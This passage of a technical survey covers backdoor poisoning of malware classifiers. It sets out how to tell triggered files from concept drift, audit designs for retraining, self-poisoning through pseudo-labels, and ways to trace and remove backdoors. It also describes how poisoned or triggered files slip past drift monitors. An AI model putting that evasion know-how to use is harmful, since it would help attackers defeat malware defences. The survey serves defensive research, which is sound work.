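If five training files lie at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 from the centre, the median is 1.4 and, with the common choice of 1.48 for *b*, the spread is 0.30. A new file at distance 2 scores about 2, and one at distance 3 scores about 5.4. Because the score uses an absolute value, a file exactly at the centre scores 4.7, so this rule can reject a file for being too close to the centre.

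CADE did well at finding malware families missing from its training data. When eight Drebin families were left out in turn, its average F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend. It did worse when the training data held few samples of a known family. With FakeInstaller left out, CADE's precision would have been 82% for analysts who wanted to find every FakeInstaller sample, because many later samples of two known families also looked new.

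Each missing family had more than 100 samples, and the team's tests on Drebin included no poisoned samples. A high score shows that a file is unfamiliar, but not why. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) makes the same criticism of drift detectors in general, which compare two distributions without examining the new samples.

Drift detectors can also miss poisoned files. Yudin and colleagues point out that some detectors monitor the error rate, which may not rise if the poisoned files keep their original classification. Others compare whole batches of data and can miss a few poisoned files in a batch that is drifting for other reasons.

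### Telling the two apart with noise

Yudin and colleagues tried to separate triggered files from drifting ones with the feature noise described earlier. They assumed the worst case, a model that already has a backdoor. For each incoming file, they replaced the values of some of its most important features with those from a randomly chosen training file, and recorded the model's raw score for "malware". They repeated this many times and calculated the percentage change from the original score to the average. A change from −2 to 2.5, for example, is 225%.

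The researchers expected triggered files to change most and drifting files to change less. The first test used network traffic from four benign applications and four botnets, with 5% of the benign training samples poisoned. To represent drift, they held one application or botnet at a time out of training. They kept the eight models whose backdoor worked at least 75% of the time.

With Gmail left out and 100 features replaced, scores changed by about 225% for triggered samples, about 150% for Gmail samples and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. The best threshold for calling a sample poisoned was between 140% and 160%, a range that includes the average Gmail sample. A company using that threshold would probably reject a lot of unpoisoned new traffic. With the Tinba botnet left out, triggered samples still stood out, but drifting samples looked the same as familiar ones.

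DUBIOUS, an earlier detector by two of the same researchers, does not account for drift. It caught 96% of poisoned traffic samples but had an overall error rate of 32%, mostly because it flagged clean traffic as poisoned. When Gmail was new to the model, the error rate rose to 72%.

The second test used 152,188 Android apps from AndroZoo, with a poison rate of 2% and small malware families representing drift. Triggered apps again changed most and drifting apps second most, but Yudin and colleagues give no detection rate. They also ran CADE on these apps and found that poisoned and drifting apps were scattered through most of its compressed space, so no distance threshold could separate them.

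The researchers knew all their drifting apps were malware, so they took the replacement values from benign apps. In the traffic test, they had used values from malware. A company would not know in advance which class its drifting files belong to.

### Attacks on a detector and its drift monitor together

A drift monitor could still be useful if it sent triggered malware to an analyst. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested this in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. A neural network classified one month of files (6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps), and an analyst examined the 500 that CADE or Transcendent, the newer version of Transcend, ranked as most drifted. The attack succeeded only if the network classified the malware as benign and the file was not among those 500. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026)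 also studies evasion that keeps drift signals low.

With 100 poisoned Windows files in its training set, the network alone classified 87% to 100% of triggered malware as benign. But the same triggers fooled an unpoisoned network 96% to 100% of the time, so poisoning did not raise the success rate. The study's success rates therefore mostly reflect evasion and are not comparable with the ASR defined earlier.

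When the drift monitor relied on an autoencoder, adding more poison could lower the attack's overall success. Yang, Lie and Papernot explain that an autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinct so that it can rebuild each one from its compressed form. Because there is limited room near the centre of the benign class, the autoencoder moves files with the trigger outwards, where they look like drift. In one Windows experiment with a small autoencoder, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased the average distance of triggered malware from 1.15 to 2.33. The distance did not grow with a larger autoencoder, so a company can't count on the effect.

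Transcendent was much easier to evade on the Windows data when it used the classifier's own last layer instead of a separate autoencoder. A company should therefore prefer a drift monitor that learns its own representation. The company could also have analysts check a random sample of files outside the top 500, though the study did not test this. The poisoning experiments added only poisoned files during retraining, so they don't show how the monitor ranks poisoned files when they are mixed with natural drift.

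### Retraining with and without the new batch

Because a drift score can't identify the cause, an auditor has to examine how the new files changed the model. Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) developed a comparison for this in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, although they studied drift without an attack. They trained a simple linear classifier on six months of Android apps. For each later month, they split the apps in half and kept one half for testing. They then trained two more models, one on the original data plus the other half, and one on the original data plus only the malware from that half.

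For each family, they counted the extra files that the updated model caught and divided by the number of apps in the month. Two families, Dnotua and Airpush, explained most of the drop in the original model's performance. New goodware made little difference. To confirm the result, they added Dnotua samples to the original training data, and detection improved significantly in later months.

Their results show that feature importance can change sharply without an attack. Concept drift raised the average weight on one web address, googletagmanager.com, from 0.69 to 41.65 for the Dnotua apps that the original model had missed. The address belongs to a legitimate Google service, and 39% of the goodware also contained it.

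A poisoning audit can build on this design:

1. Keep a fixed trusted test set that never enters training.
2. Divide the new batch in half, one half for training and one for testing.
3. Train an old model on the existing data, a malware-only update that adds the new malware, and a full update that adds the new goodware as well. Use several random seeds for each.
4. Count changed verdicts by malware family and by source, using the provenance records.
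5. Group the new goodware into clusters, and find those whose files the full update scores as much more benign than the malware-only update does.
6. Retrain without each of the few clusters that account for most of the difference.

The separate models and the count by family come from Chow and colleagues. The count by source, the clusters and the application to poison are inferences, and none of the studies discussed here has tested them together. Clean-label poison is in the goodware, so its effect should appear in the difference between the malware-only update and the full update. As Chow and colleagues note of their own method, this one needs correct labels for the new files, and repeatedly retraining complex models may take too much computation.

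### Copying a cluster's values into known malware

Step 4 can easily miss a backdoor, because the test sets probably contain no malware with the trigger. A company can create the missing test files as feature vectors. This test is also an inference, but two published methods resemble it. Yudin and colleagues replace features to damage a possible trigger. To explain why a file is drifting, CADE replaces its feature values with those of a typical training file and finds the few replacements that bring it closest to the class. For one Android family, this cut the average distance to the nearest class centre from 5.36 to 0.07.

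The test works in the opposite direction, by adding a suspect cluster's values to malware:

1. List the features on which nearly all files in the cluster share a value that is uncommon in other goodware.
2. Write those values into the vectors of known malware that the malware-only update detects.
3. Classify the changed vectors with the malware-only update and the full update.
4. Count the files that the malware-only update still detects and the full update calls benign.
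5. Repeat the test with control clusters of similar size, copying the same number of features.

The malware-only update shows how often the copied values fool a detector that was not trained on the new goodware. The controls show how many verdicts change when a company adds any new group of goodware. If a cluster changes far more verdicts than the controls do, the fully updated detector has probably learned to treat the cluster's shared values as a sign that a file is benign.

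### One month's audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A company with 600,000 training files receives 20,000 new malicious files and 20,000 new benign ones. It uses half of each for training and half for testing, and it has a trusted test set of 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files.

| Test files | Old model | Malware-only update | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted malware detected, of 10,000 | 9,700 | 9,710 | 9,705 |
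| Trusted goodware flagged, of 10,000 | 50 | 55 | 52 |
| New malware detected, of 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,600 | 9,590 |
| New malware family detected, of 800 | 240 | 760 | 756 |
| New goodware flagged, of 10,000 | 160 | 170 | 90 |

Results on the trusted set change by no more than the variation between seeds. The malware-only update catches 600 more new malicious files than the old model, and 520 of them belong to one new family. This is ordinary drift, so the company should keep those samples.

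The full update flags 80 fewer new benign files than the malware-only update, and two clusters account for 70 of that difference. The first contains 500 training files from a new version of a popular installer, which 180 submitters sent throughout the month. The second contains 400 training files that six accounts sent within the same five days. Those 400 files are 4% of the new goodware in training but less than 0.1% of the whole training set.

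The company copies 12 shared values from each cluster into 1,000 known malicious files. In this example, the full update also misses every file that the malware-only update misses.

| Source of the copied values | Missed by the malware-only update | Missed by the full update | Newly missed | Newly missed, as a share of files the malware-only update detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installer cluster | 90 | 125 | 35 | 4% |
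| Six-account cluster | 60 | 640 | 580 | 62% |
| Control clusters, average of five | 50 | 62 | 12 | 1% |

If individual controls range from 0% to 5%, the installer cluster is within the normal range and the six-account cluster is far outside it. The company retrains without the six-account cluster's 400 files. If the share of newly missed files falls to the level of the controls, the company has good evidence that those files created the backdoor. It would then trace the accounts' earlier files and repair any released model trained on them. The audit trains four models with three seeds each, which takes two hours at ten minutes per run.

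A family-selective backdoor could stay within the range of the controls, so the company should also count the newly missed files for each family.

The comparison can also miss poison from earlier months. If the existing training data already contains the trigger, the malware-only update has the backdoor too, and both models miss the same files. A company should therefore keep an older model, for example from a year ago, and test the copied values on it as well. The test can also fail if the poisoned files use ordinary values and never form a cluster.

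### Poisoning by a model's own labels

A detector can corrupt its own training data even without an attacker. Expert labels are expensive, so some systems train on pseudo-labels, the detector's own verdicts on new files. *DroidEvolver* (2019) presents an Android malware detector that updates itself this way, without true labels or human help.

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, removed sources of bias from DroidEvolver's original evaluation and found that its performance soon fell as the model poisoned itself by training on its own wrong labels. Suppose a detector labels 600 of 1,000 files from a new malware family as benign, then trains on those labels. The next version learns from 600 wrong labels and 400 right ones, so it may mislabel even more of the family the following month.

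Accepting only confident verdicts reduces the problem but does not solve it. *MORPH* (2024) notes that even highly confident predictions can be wrong, and *CADE* makes the same point about files from classes missing from the training data. Kan and colleagues built DroidEvolver++, a more robust version of DroidEvolver, and recommend methods that let only high-quality pseudo-labels into an update. *MORPH* combines pseudo-labels with expert labels for selected files, and *ADAPT* (2025) proposes pseudo-labelling meant to limit self-reinforcing errors. Labelling by experts or in a sandbox still takes time and money, so Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, look for ways to adapt without it.

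The audit can find this damage if the test labels come from outside the model. The updated detector will catch fewer files of the affected family than the old one did, and the model itself will have assigned most of the wrong labels in that family. Self-labelling could also strengthen an existing backdoor, because the detector would label malware containing the trigger as benign and then train on it. This last point is an inference from how the two failures work, and Kan and colleagues do not address it in the summary of their results.

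### Signs of drift and signs of poisoning

Several signs seem suspicious but occur in both cases. The table combines published findings with inferences from the audit above.

| Sign after retraining | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the gain comes from one new malware family | Drift | Two families explained most of the drop that Chow and colleagues studied |
| A new goodware cluster comes from many unrelated, long-standing sources | Drift | An attacker would need to control many of them |
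| A new goodware cluster comes from a few new accounts within days | Poisoning, weakly | A small publisher's first release looks similar |
| Copied values make the full update miss far more malware than the malware-only update, and more than the controls do | Poisoning | The new goodware taught the model to trust those values |
| Copied values fool both updates equally | Neither | The detector may be weak against evasion, or older poison may be present |
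| Antivirus labels flip while the files' features barely change | Poisoning | Drift in a program usually changes its features too |
| One feature becomes much more important | Neither | A harmless web address did so without an attack |
| CADE or Transcend gives a file a high drift score | Neither | The score measures only unfamiliarity |
| Accuracy on ordinary files stays the same | Neither | A backdoor hardly affects it |
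| Detection of a family falls, and its wrong labels came from the detector | Self-poisoning | The model is learning from its own mistakes |

Flipped antivirus labels can be a sign of poisoning, as in the attack that Yang, Wang and colleagues tested. Scanners also change labels when they correct early mistakes, so a company should check whether the flipped files are edited copies of older ones or the same files with newer verdicts. An attack can also lower overall detection. In *Trust Under Siege*, false antivirus labels on 1% of the training set lowered detectors' performance by 15% at low false positive rates, which a company could easily mistake for drift.

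## Tracing and removing a backdoor found after training

A company may learn that its audit missed a backdoor only when the detector fails. For example, an incident team might find malware on a customer's machine that last month's detector flags but the retrained one misses. This file is valuable evidence because it probably contains the backdoor's trigger.

The miss may have a cause other than poisoning, so the company should run the file through its older models and, if it has one, a model trained only on verified files. If those models detect the file, something in the newer training data probably changed the verdict. If they miss it too, the malware may be of a new kind, its author may have edited it to evade detection, or the poison may be older than the models.

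### Tracing the failure to training files

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one misclassified input and searches for the training samples that caused the mistake. It needs the network and its full training set, but no trusted set. It tests groups of samples because a single poisoned sample usually has little effect. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of each training sample separately, had less than 69% precision and recall in one of the paper's image tests.

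For a malware detector, the method has five steps:

1. For each training file, calculate the gradient that would push the network's last layer towards an uninformative answer, a 50% chance of malware. Files with similar gradients affect the network in similar ways.
2. Split the files into two clusters by running k-means on these gradients.
3. Make a copy of the network that has "unlearned" one cluster. To do this, fine-tune the network (train it further) towards the 50% answer on that cluster and the recorded labels on all other files.
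4. Run the missed malware through the copy. If the copy is at least as confident as the original that the malware is benign, discard the cluster from the search. Test the other cluster in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining files until no cluster can be split off and discarded. The files left over are the likely poison.

Let *F* be the original network, *F*<sup>−</sup> the copy, *x* the missed malware and ℓ the loss. The method discards a cluster if

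ℓ(*F*(*x*), benign) ≥ ℓ(*F*<sup>−</sup>(*x*), benign).

Unlearning clean files should make the model more confident in its wrong answer, because the poison then has a larger share of the influence, while unlearning the poison should make that confidence drop sharply. In a test on images with false labels, confidence in the wrong answer was roughly 91% originally (a loss of 0.09), 98% after unlearning a clean cluster (0.02) and 0.1% after unlearning a poisoned one (6.91).

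### Precision and recall on malware

Shan and colleagues tested the method on EmberNN with a clean-label backdoor. It identified the poisoned EMBER files with 99.2% precision and 98.2% recall, in about 58 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor. Spectral signatures had 2.1% precision and 15.1% recall on the same task. The tracing method has an advantage in this comparison because it uses a file that contains the trigger, while a filter has to work before anyone has seen such a file.

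If an attack used 6,000 poisoned files, tracing at those rates would find 5,892 of them and wrongly flag about 48 clean files. A company should therefore not blame an account for a single flagged file. An account that sent hundreds of flagged files is a much more likely culprit, and the provenance records would show what else it submitted.

The 108 missed files could still matter, since Tian and colleagues backdoored a neural network with only 30. On a face-recognition task, Shan and colleagues found that the samples their method missed contributed little to the attack. When they removed those samples and repeated the attack, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed a random set of the same size. They did not report this test for malware, so a company should retrain without the flagged files and check whether the backdoor is gone.

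The malware test also used a trigger of 128 features, whereas Severi and colleagues' tool for real Windows programs could control only 17. A smaller trigger might be harder to trace. Shan and colleagues tested several ways to hide poison from the method, but left the malware attack out of most of those tests because its trigger was fixed. On images, moving poisoned samples closer to clean ones weakened the attack before it made the tracing fail.

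Tracing may suit family-selective backdoors because the missed malware comes from the protected family, so the company doesn't have to guess which family to test. In image tests with triggers that worked only on certain inputs, precision and recall fell by less than 4%. Nobody appears to have tried the method on Jigsaw Puzzle, the family-selective attack on Android detectors. Tracing also handles one failure at a time, so a second, unrelated backdoor would remain.

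Running time grows in proportion to the number of training files, so 60 million files would take about four days on the same machine, though the work can be split between machines. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends poison tracing to models that many parties train together.

LightGBM has no last layer and no weights to fine-tune, so steps 1 and 3 don't apply to it. A company could instead run the group test described earlier, measuring the missed file's score rather than accuracy. With 50 groups and ten minutes per run, the test would take a little over eight hours. It could miss poison spread over several groups.

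### Why ordinary fine-tuning leaves the backdoor

The simplest way to repair a network without identifying the poisoned files is to fine-tune it on files known to be clean. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) explains that this often fails because a well-trained network already has a small loss on clean data, so further training barely changes its weights and the backdoor survives.

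*PBP* shows that fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor from a malware classifier. The experiment used an EMBER network with a 1% poison rate and fine-tuned it on clean data equal to 10% of the training set, or about 60,000 files. The attack success rate was 98.8% before fine-tuning and 99.5% after it. The rate was also above 99% after four variants of fine-tuning that reset, froze or shifted parts of the network.

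Fine-pruning first removes neurons that clean data rarely activates, on the theory that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the rest. In tests by Xin and colleagues, this type of repair barely weakened the backdoor in MalConv.

### Reversing the training of suspicious neurons

PBP, short for post-training backdoor purification, looks for neurons whose activations the backdoor has distorted. It uses the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network and store their mean and variance from training. Poisoned files contributed to those stored values, so they contain traces of the backdoor. The repair has four steps:

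1. Train a new network on the clean set with two goals, to classify the files correctly and to match the mean and variance of the suspect network's activations in each layer.
2. In each layer, mark the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients during this training. Discard the new network, which has learned from too little data to use.
3. Add a small amount of random noise to the suspect network's weights.
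4. Fine-tune the suspect network on the clean set, alternating ordinary updates with updates that reverse the direction for the marked neurons.

An ordinary update subtracts *ηg* from a weight *w*, where *g* is the weight's gradient and *η* is the learning rate. A reversed update adds *ηg* instead. With a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.004, an ordinary update lowers the weight by 0.002 and a reversed update raises it by 0.002. Reversing every update would damage ordinary classification as well as the backdoor, so PBP alternates between the two kinds of update.

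The team tested PBP on EMBER with an explanation-guided backdoor and on AndroZoo apps with a Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor that protects the Kuguo family. The table shows results after repair for clean sets of different sizes, given as a share of the training set. Before repair, accuracy was about 99% on EMBER and 98.5% to 98.7% on AndroZoo.

| Poison rate | AndroZoo, 1% clean: ASR | Accuracy | AndroZoo, 10% clean: ASR | Accuracy | EMBER, 10% clean: ASR | Accuracy |
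|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.9% | 91.3% | 3.8% | 96.8% | 17.8% | 96.6% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 92.9% | 13.3% | 96.9% | 15.4% | 96.5% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 94.0% | 4.7% | 96.6% | 17.8% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 95.7% | 0.9% | 96.9% | 17.6% | 96.4% |

The paper's main claim is that clean data equal to 1% of the training set cuts the attack success rate from 100% to almost 0%. This applies only to AndroZoo, where the clean set held about 1,000 apps and the attack success rate before repair was between 83% and 99%.

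### The cost of the repair

The drop in accuracy is more serious than it looks, because about 90% of the AndroZoo apps are benign. A detector that called every app benign would be about 90% accurate, and the worst repaired network was 91.3% accurate.

*PBP* attributes the lost accuracy to benign files that the repaired network flags as malware. If all the extra errors are false positives, the false positive rate rose by about 8 percentage points in that worst case, about 2 points with the larger Android clean set, and about 5 points on EMBER, or about 50,000 extra false alarms per million benign files.

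Training the repaired Android network for another 20 passes over the 10% clean set recovered some of the lost accuracy, bringing it to between 97.5% and 98.2%. The ASR was then between 0.03% and 8.3%, so the backdoor did not return.

The clean set also needs enough variety. When it contained only three of the 323 malware families in the AndroZoo training set, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. With about 30 families, the rate fell to 0.6%. When the clean set had only one malicious app for every 100 benign ones, the rate was still 49%.

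The developers suggest collecting samples from public malware archives. This helps with the malicious half of the clean set, but clean-label poison is in goodware, which the company would have to verify itself. The developers assume the clean set contains no poison and leave the effect of contamination to future work.

### What PBP removed

An unpoisoned network misclassified 70.2% of the EMBER malware with the trigger, so most of the attack's success did not depend on poisoning. After PBP repaired the poisoned network, the attack success rate was about 15% to 18%, well below the unpoisoned network's rate. PBP therefore made the network harder to fool in general, perhaps partly by making it more likely to call any file malicious.

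The Jigsaw Puzzle result is better evidence that PBP removes backdoors, because the trigger fooled an unpoisoned network only 0.01% of the time. However, the Kuguo family has 2,845 apps, more than any of the ten families in the original Jigsaw Puzzle tests.

Because Kuguo is a large family, the repair has far more examples of the protected malware than it would for a small one. The lowest poison rate was also 0.5%, five times the rate in the original tests.

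PBP works only on neural networks because it needs layers, activations and gradients, which have no equivalent in tree models. Continuing to train a LightGBM model adds new trees, but the old ones, including any that split on the trigger, still contribute to the final score. No study discussed here offers a way to repair a tree model without retraining it.

### Making the network forget

Selective Amnesia also doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. The defender fine-tunes the network on a few clean samples with deliberately wrong labels until it loses both its normal accuracy and the backdoor. The defender then trains it on correctly labelled clean samples, which should restore the accuracy but not the backdoor.

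On three image data sets, Zhu and colleagues needed clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set for the forgetting step and 10% for recovery. For models from a backdoor-detection competition, 0.1% was enough for recovery. On the MNIST digits, the repair was about 30 times faster than training from scratch.

It did worse on security data. In a 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues adapted it to a neural network that detects botnet traffic in CTU-13. A clean set of 1% of the training data did not stop the attack. A clean set of 5% reduced the attack success rate only from about 0.65 to 0.30. Using 10% helped more but still did not remove the backdoor.

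The number of classes may be part of the reason. With ten classes, a wrong label can be any of nine others, which scrambles what the network has learned. With two classes, the wrong label is always the opposite one, so the network might learn to reverse its answers and then reverse them back, leaving the trigger intact. Severi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also object that these repairs need clean data, because checking security data takes expert time. Checking 5% of a 600,000-file training set, or 30,000 files, would take 2,500 hours at five minutes per file.

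### Retraining, repairing or rolling back

A company can also return to an earlier model, or retrain from scratch without the suspected files. If it has worked out the trigger, it can add the trigger's values to known malware and train on those files with the label "malicious". This is a targeted form of unlearning, and the company can also apply it to a tree model if it retrains the model from scratch.

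| Option | Verified clean data | Computing cost | Models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the suspects | Only a test set | One full run, plus the tracing | Any | Missed poison can restore the backdoor |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% of the training set in the EMBER test | Low | Neural networks | ASR stayed above 99% |
| PBP | 1% to 10% | Low | Neural networks | More false alarms |
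| Selective Amnesia | More than 10% on network traffic | Low | Neural networks | Backdoor only partly removed |
| Unlearning a known trigger | Known malware | Short fine-tuning or one full run | Any, with retraining | Covers only the trigger the company found |
| Rollback | Only a test set | Almost none | Any | Misses newer malware |

For a company that has its own training data, retraining without the suspected samples is usually the best choice. Severi and colleagues point out that security models tend to be small and quick to retrain, so repairing one saves little time. Repair makes more sense for a company that bought a network from a supplier and never had the training data, which is the situation PBP assumes.

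Repairing a network leaves the poisoned files in the training set. If the company retrains on the same collection, the backdoor may come back, so the company still has to trace and remove the files.

Rolling back to an earlier model is a useful stopgap while the company traces the poison and tests a new model. The earlier model must predate the oldest suspected file, which the company can check only if it recorded first-seen dates. In the invented audit example, rolling back would let through 590 more of the 10,000 new malicious files. None of the studies discussed here measured how much rollback reduces a real detector's ability to catch malware.

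### Checking that the backdoor is gone

The replacement model should detect the malware that revealed the problem, but this alone is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. The model may have learned to recognise that one file, or the repair may have moved its score just past the threshold. The company should therefore repeat the audit's test by copying the values that the suspected files share into known malware, and count the misses separately for the family that revealed the problem.

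The replacement model should be compared with a model that was not trained on the suspected samples, such as an earlier one. If that model misses 70% of the triggered malware, as the clean EMBER network did, a replacement that also misses 70% may be free of the backdoor.

The company should compare the original and repaired models at the same false positive rate on trusted goodware. Suppose a repaired network detects 95% of triggered malware but flags 3% of goodware, compared with 0.5% before the repair. If raising the threshold to restore the 0.5% rate cuts detection of triggered malware to 60%, much of the apparent repair came from flagging more files of every kind. If the company retrains a model without the suspected files, it should also train a control model that leaves out an equal number of random benign files instead. If both retrained models detect the malware that the original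 missed, the suspected files may not have caused the failure, and the company should resume the search before it blames anyone.
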